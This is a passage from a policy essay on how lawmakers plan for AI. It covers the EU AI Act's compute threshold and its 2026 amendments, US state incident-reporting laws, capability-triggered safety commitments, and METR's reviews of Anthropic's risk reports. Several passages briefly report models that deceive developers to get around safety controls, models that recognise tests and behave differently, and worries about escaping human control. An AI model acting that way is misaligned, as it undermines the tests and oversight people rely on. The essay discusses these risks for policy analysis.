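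The proposal let the Commission add new high-risk uses to the annex without a new law, but only within the eight areas already listed. The drafters had therefore planned for new uses of AI, but not for a single product that could be used in all eight areas. GPT-3 had been available for almost a year, but they still pictured a separate program for each job, as the Stanford panel had in 2016.

### Changes before and after ChatGPT

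EU governments noticed the gap a year before ChatGPT. In November 2021 Slovenia, then chairing their negotiations, proposed the first text on general-purpose AI. It mostly exempted such systems, leaving the duties to whoever turned one into a high-risk product. France, the next chair, reversed this in 2022. The governments adopted their joint position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's launch. Under that text, a general-purpose system that people might use for a high-risk purpose would have to meet some of the high-risk duties, and the Commission would decide later how they applied. A supplier could avoid these duties by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions.

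In June 2023, after ChatGPT's release, the European Parliament voted to put duties on the underlying models, whatever people used them for. France, Germany and Italy objected that November and asked for codes of conduct instead, partly to protect young European AI companies. Negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023, and the EU published the Act in July 2024.

The final Act sets two levels of duties for suppliers of general-purpose models. Nearly all must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Suppliers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The old list of high-risk uses remains, and a company that adapts a general chatbot for one of them, such as marking exams, takes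 on the high-risk duties itself. The Act does not limit how often a general chatbot may invent facts.

### The threshold of 10²⁵ operations

Lawmakers chose to presume that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training takes about six operations per weight for each piece of text, so Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion pieces of text, needed about 6 × 10²³, or one-seventeenth of the threshold. In December 2023, probably only a handful of models, including GPT-4, exceeded the threshold.

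The threshold is practical because a company can estimate the amount of computing before training starts, and a model's poor performance on a test doesn't change that amount. But using the threshold to measure danger relies on a forecast that the computing used in training will remain a good guide to what a model can do.

Better training methods weaken the link between computing and capability. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of text prediction had been halving about every eight months. At that pace, matching a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train in December 2023 would take about 4 × 10²³ in December 2026. A fixed threshold therefore misses increasingly capable models.

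Reasoning models, which appeared two months after the EU published the Act, make the threshold an even weaker guide to ability. Training for reasoning counts towards the total, but it can add a great deal of ability with little computing. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion weights active at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion pieces of text, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. DeepSeek then used V3 to make the reasoning model R1. By the company's figures, this took about 5% as much chip time as training V3, and the score on a mathematics competition rose from 39% to 80%. R1 was among the best models in the world when it came out in January 2025, yet by this estimate it was well below the threshold.

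Reasoning models also do more computing after training, when they answer questions, and none of this counts towards the threshold. A model that writes 20,000 tokens of working instead of a 500-token answer does about forty times as much computing for that question.

Lawmakers allowed the Commission to change the threshold. It can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, based on evidence such as benchmark results or the number of users. The threshold is therefore more useful as a first filter than as a measure of danger. But officials can correct for a dangerous model that the filter missed only if they notice it.

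### The 2026 amendments

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the duties should begin once the standards were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. This would have tied the start to an observed event, but lawmakers preferred fixed dates. Under the amended law, duties for stand-alone high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and others follow in August 2028, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). The duty to tell people they are talking to a machine took effect on time.

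The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) reports that the amendments also banned "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. *EU AI Act implementation*, a commentary from the EU research project ALFIE, adds that the amendments simplified the duties of smaller organisations.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that lawmakers delayed those demands without fixing them. The delay gives regulators more time to learn, but the list of high-risk uses is still based on the 2021 idea that a system has one purpose. A company that prepared for August 2026 has also learned that EU deadlines can move, which gives it a reason to prepare late next time.

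### State laws that assume less

American states have written narrower laws that depend less on knowing what AI will do. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they will assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require such reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect the same month and will be the first state law to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

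Incident reporting needs the least foresight. Lawmakers have to name the kinds of harm that matter, but they don't have to predict which product will cause them or when. Officials then learn about failures that nobody predicted. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training after a series of incidents in which their models misbehaved, so incidents can change what companies do.

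But officials will only learn about the kinds of harm that a reporting law lists. California's list includes injuries caused by a loss of control over a model, and models that deceive their developers to get around safety controls, but not invented court decisions. Damien Charlotin's database is the best record of those, and no law required anyone to send him a case. Incident reports also arrive after the harm, which is acceptable for a false citation but not for an engineered disease.

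Under safety frameworks, each company does the forecasting by deciding which dangers to watch for and what to do about them. Outsiders can compare the frameworks with each other and with what the companies do. But a company can rewrite its own promises. California at least requires a company that makes an important change to its framework to publish its reasons within 30 days.

Audits let outsiders see evidence that a company would not publish, but auditors need a standard to check against. Cotra argues that talk of auditing and verifying AI safety has got ahead of the science, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. An auditor can already check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but it is much harder to tell whether those tests would have found the danger.

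California has also planned for its definitions to go out of date. Its law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold with the same weakness as the EU's. But a state agency must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the threshold. The differences between the three states could show which rules work best, though a federal law might end the comparison. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden significant parts of state law.

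### Commitments triggered by what models can do

Some companies have promised to add safeguards when their models reach certain abilities. Anthropic published the first major policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. Such a policy needs no dates. For example, if a model becomes able to give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, whether in 2025 or 2035, the company must strengthen its security and its controls on use. But the company must foresee which abilities will be dangerous and have tests that can detect them.

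Anthropic applied its policy in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards to keep it from helping with such weapons. The company could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it had not established that it had. Acting on that doubt is sensible when the test is uncertain, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the model is safe.

A company can change or drop a voluntary trigger. Mowshowitz reports critics' complaint that the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's commitment to slow or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risks were under control. Dario Amodei, who heads the company, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. He has a point, because nobody in 2023 could have written good rules for the models of 2026. But a company is under the most commercial pressure to change a threshold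 when its models are close to reaching it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists revised thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

### When a trigger comes too late

A government that sets triggers for new AI safeguards has to allow for the time it takes to build them. Suppose it wants safeguards in place by the time AI can complete software projects that take a person four working weeks, and needs eight months to build them. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it will grow fourfold in that time, so the government has to start building when AI can complete one-week projects. If the doubling time is seven months, it can wait until AI can complete projects of about nine working days. In either case, if the government waited until AI could complete four-week projects, the safeguards would be eight months late.

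The tests have to be good enough to show that AI has reached the threshold, and METR's reviews of Anthropic's evidence suggest that this is the harder problem. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, relying partly on a survey of how the models were used inside the company. METR (2026) found the sample too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since. It asked for more leading indicators, which are measurements that would change before full automation arrived.

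In October METR reviewed a different part of the August report, on whether Anthropic's models might act against human wishes when a lot is at stake. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. This undermines the idea of a trigger, because if the main protection is the models' lack of ability, it weakens with every new model, and the tests may not detect when it has gone.

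The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could also have vetoed it but removed nothing, and METR kept all its conclusions.

A third review, based on much more access, came out in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The models may therefore have crossed it months before anyone outside the company could say so. No catastrophe followed, and the threshold is supposed to come well before the danger. But if it takes four months to establish that models have crossed it, much of the time the warning was meant to provide is lost.

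Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. METR (2026) raised this worry in March about Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. In its August report, Anthropic accepts that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, so a test may miss an ability that is there. It also accepts that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow, so an ability may appear between tests.

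### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report, first published in full in January 2025 by an international group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on limited evidence may impose useless or unnecessary measures, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may be unprepared or too late to prevent the harm. The dilemma is especially hard with AI because its abilities can improve suddenly, leaving little time between the first clear evidence and the harm.

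The report describes two ways to reduce the dilemma. A rule can require safeguards once new evidence of risk appears, or it can require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. The first approach needs tests that detect danger early, and the second needs tests that establish safety. METR's reviews suggest that companies have neither kind of test for the most serious risks.

How much evidence lawmakers should wait for depends on how easily people can recover from a mistake. Waiting was reasonable for hallucination because courts found the false citations, punished the lawyers and could correct the record, while a law written in 2021 to prevent the problem might well have banned useful products. Nobody could undo a pandemic that a model helped someone start, so it makes sense to act on much weaker evidence of that risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) makes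 a similar argument about harms from which humanity could never recover.

### Resilience, or preparing for 2027

In November 2026 two groups published very different plans within hours of each other. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever AI turns out to do. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will spread only as fast as people and organisations change. For example, if AI designs a new drug in a day, the clinical trial still takes years. They want to ask how to speed up trials safely, rather than treat the delay as fixed or assume that superintelligence will remove it.

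Their best argument is that capable models will be widely available, so a defence that depends on every model behaving well will eventually fail. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the example of phishing, in which criminals send emails to trick people into revealing passwords. A model asked to write a persuasive email often has no information about whether the request comes from a criminal or a marketing department. Email filters and better log-in systems stop the attack whichever model wrote the message, and are worth having even if AI progress stalls.

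Resilience takes time to build, however, and adoption is not always slow enough to leave that time. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) finds that AI is rapidly becoming part of the core functioning of American critical infrastructure, and that adoption is advancing faster than the ability to guard against the risks.

The AI Futures Project thinks there is very little time. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to replace a company's human researchers in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Ideally, they want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

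Companies do not yet know how to make sure that such an AI researcher shares their aims. The group argues that if they use an unreliable one to build its successors, people may lose the chance to fix the mistake. The group also thinks a company ahead of its rivals cannot simply take its time, because China could probably steal its training methods. On the group's timetable, most of the new rules would come too late, since the EU's high-risk duties start in December 2027 and the first Illinois audits in 2028.

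Several of the group's methods give dates between early 2027 and mid-2028, but many of them extrapolate from one company's recent data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The group's forecasts also changed a lot in three months, mostly because of one METR report, and new evidence could move them back. A pause would delay useful products as well as dangerous ones. Companies would also have to prove to each other that they were keeping to it, the kind of verification Cotra thinks is premature.

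The two groups' plans overlap more than their forecasts do. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, though they object to protecting existing institutions for their own sake. Governments could prepare for a pause without starting one, by working out how to verify it and who would have the authority to order it. That would cost far less than a pause and would be useful if either group is right.

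The groups disagree most about whether AI can do open-ended research, where answers are hard to check. METR found the speed-up at Anthropic on well-specified tasks. When Kapoor and colleagues had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. Kapoor's group plans to repeat the test regularly with newer models. The case for expecting years of warning will be much weaker if reviewers start to accept the papers. If companies still depend on human researchers at the end of 2027, the AI Futures Project will have been wrong about the date, and governments that planned only for that date will need another plan.
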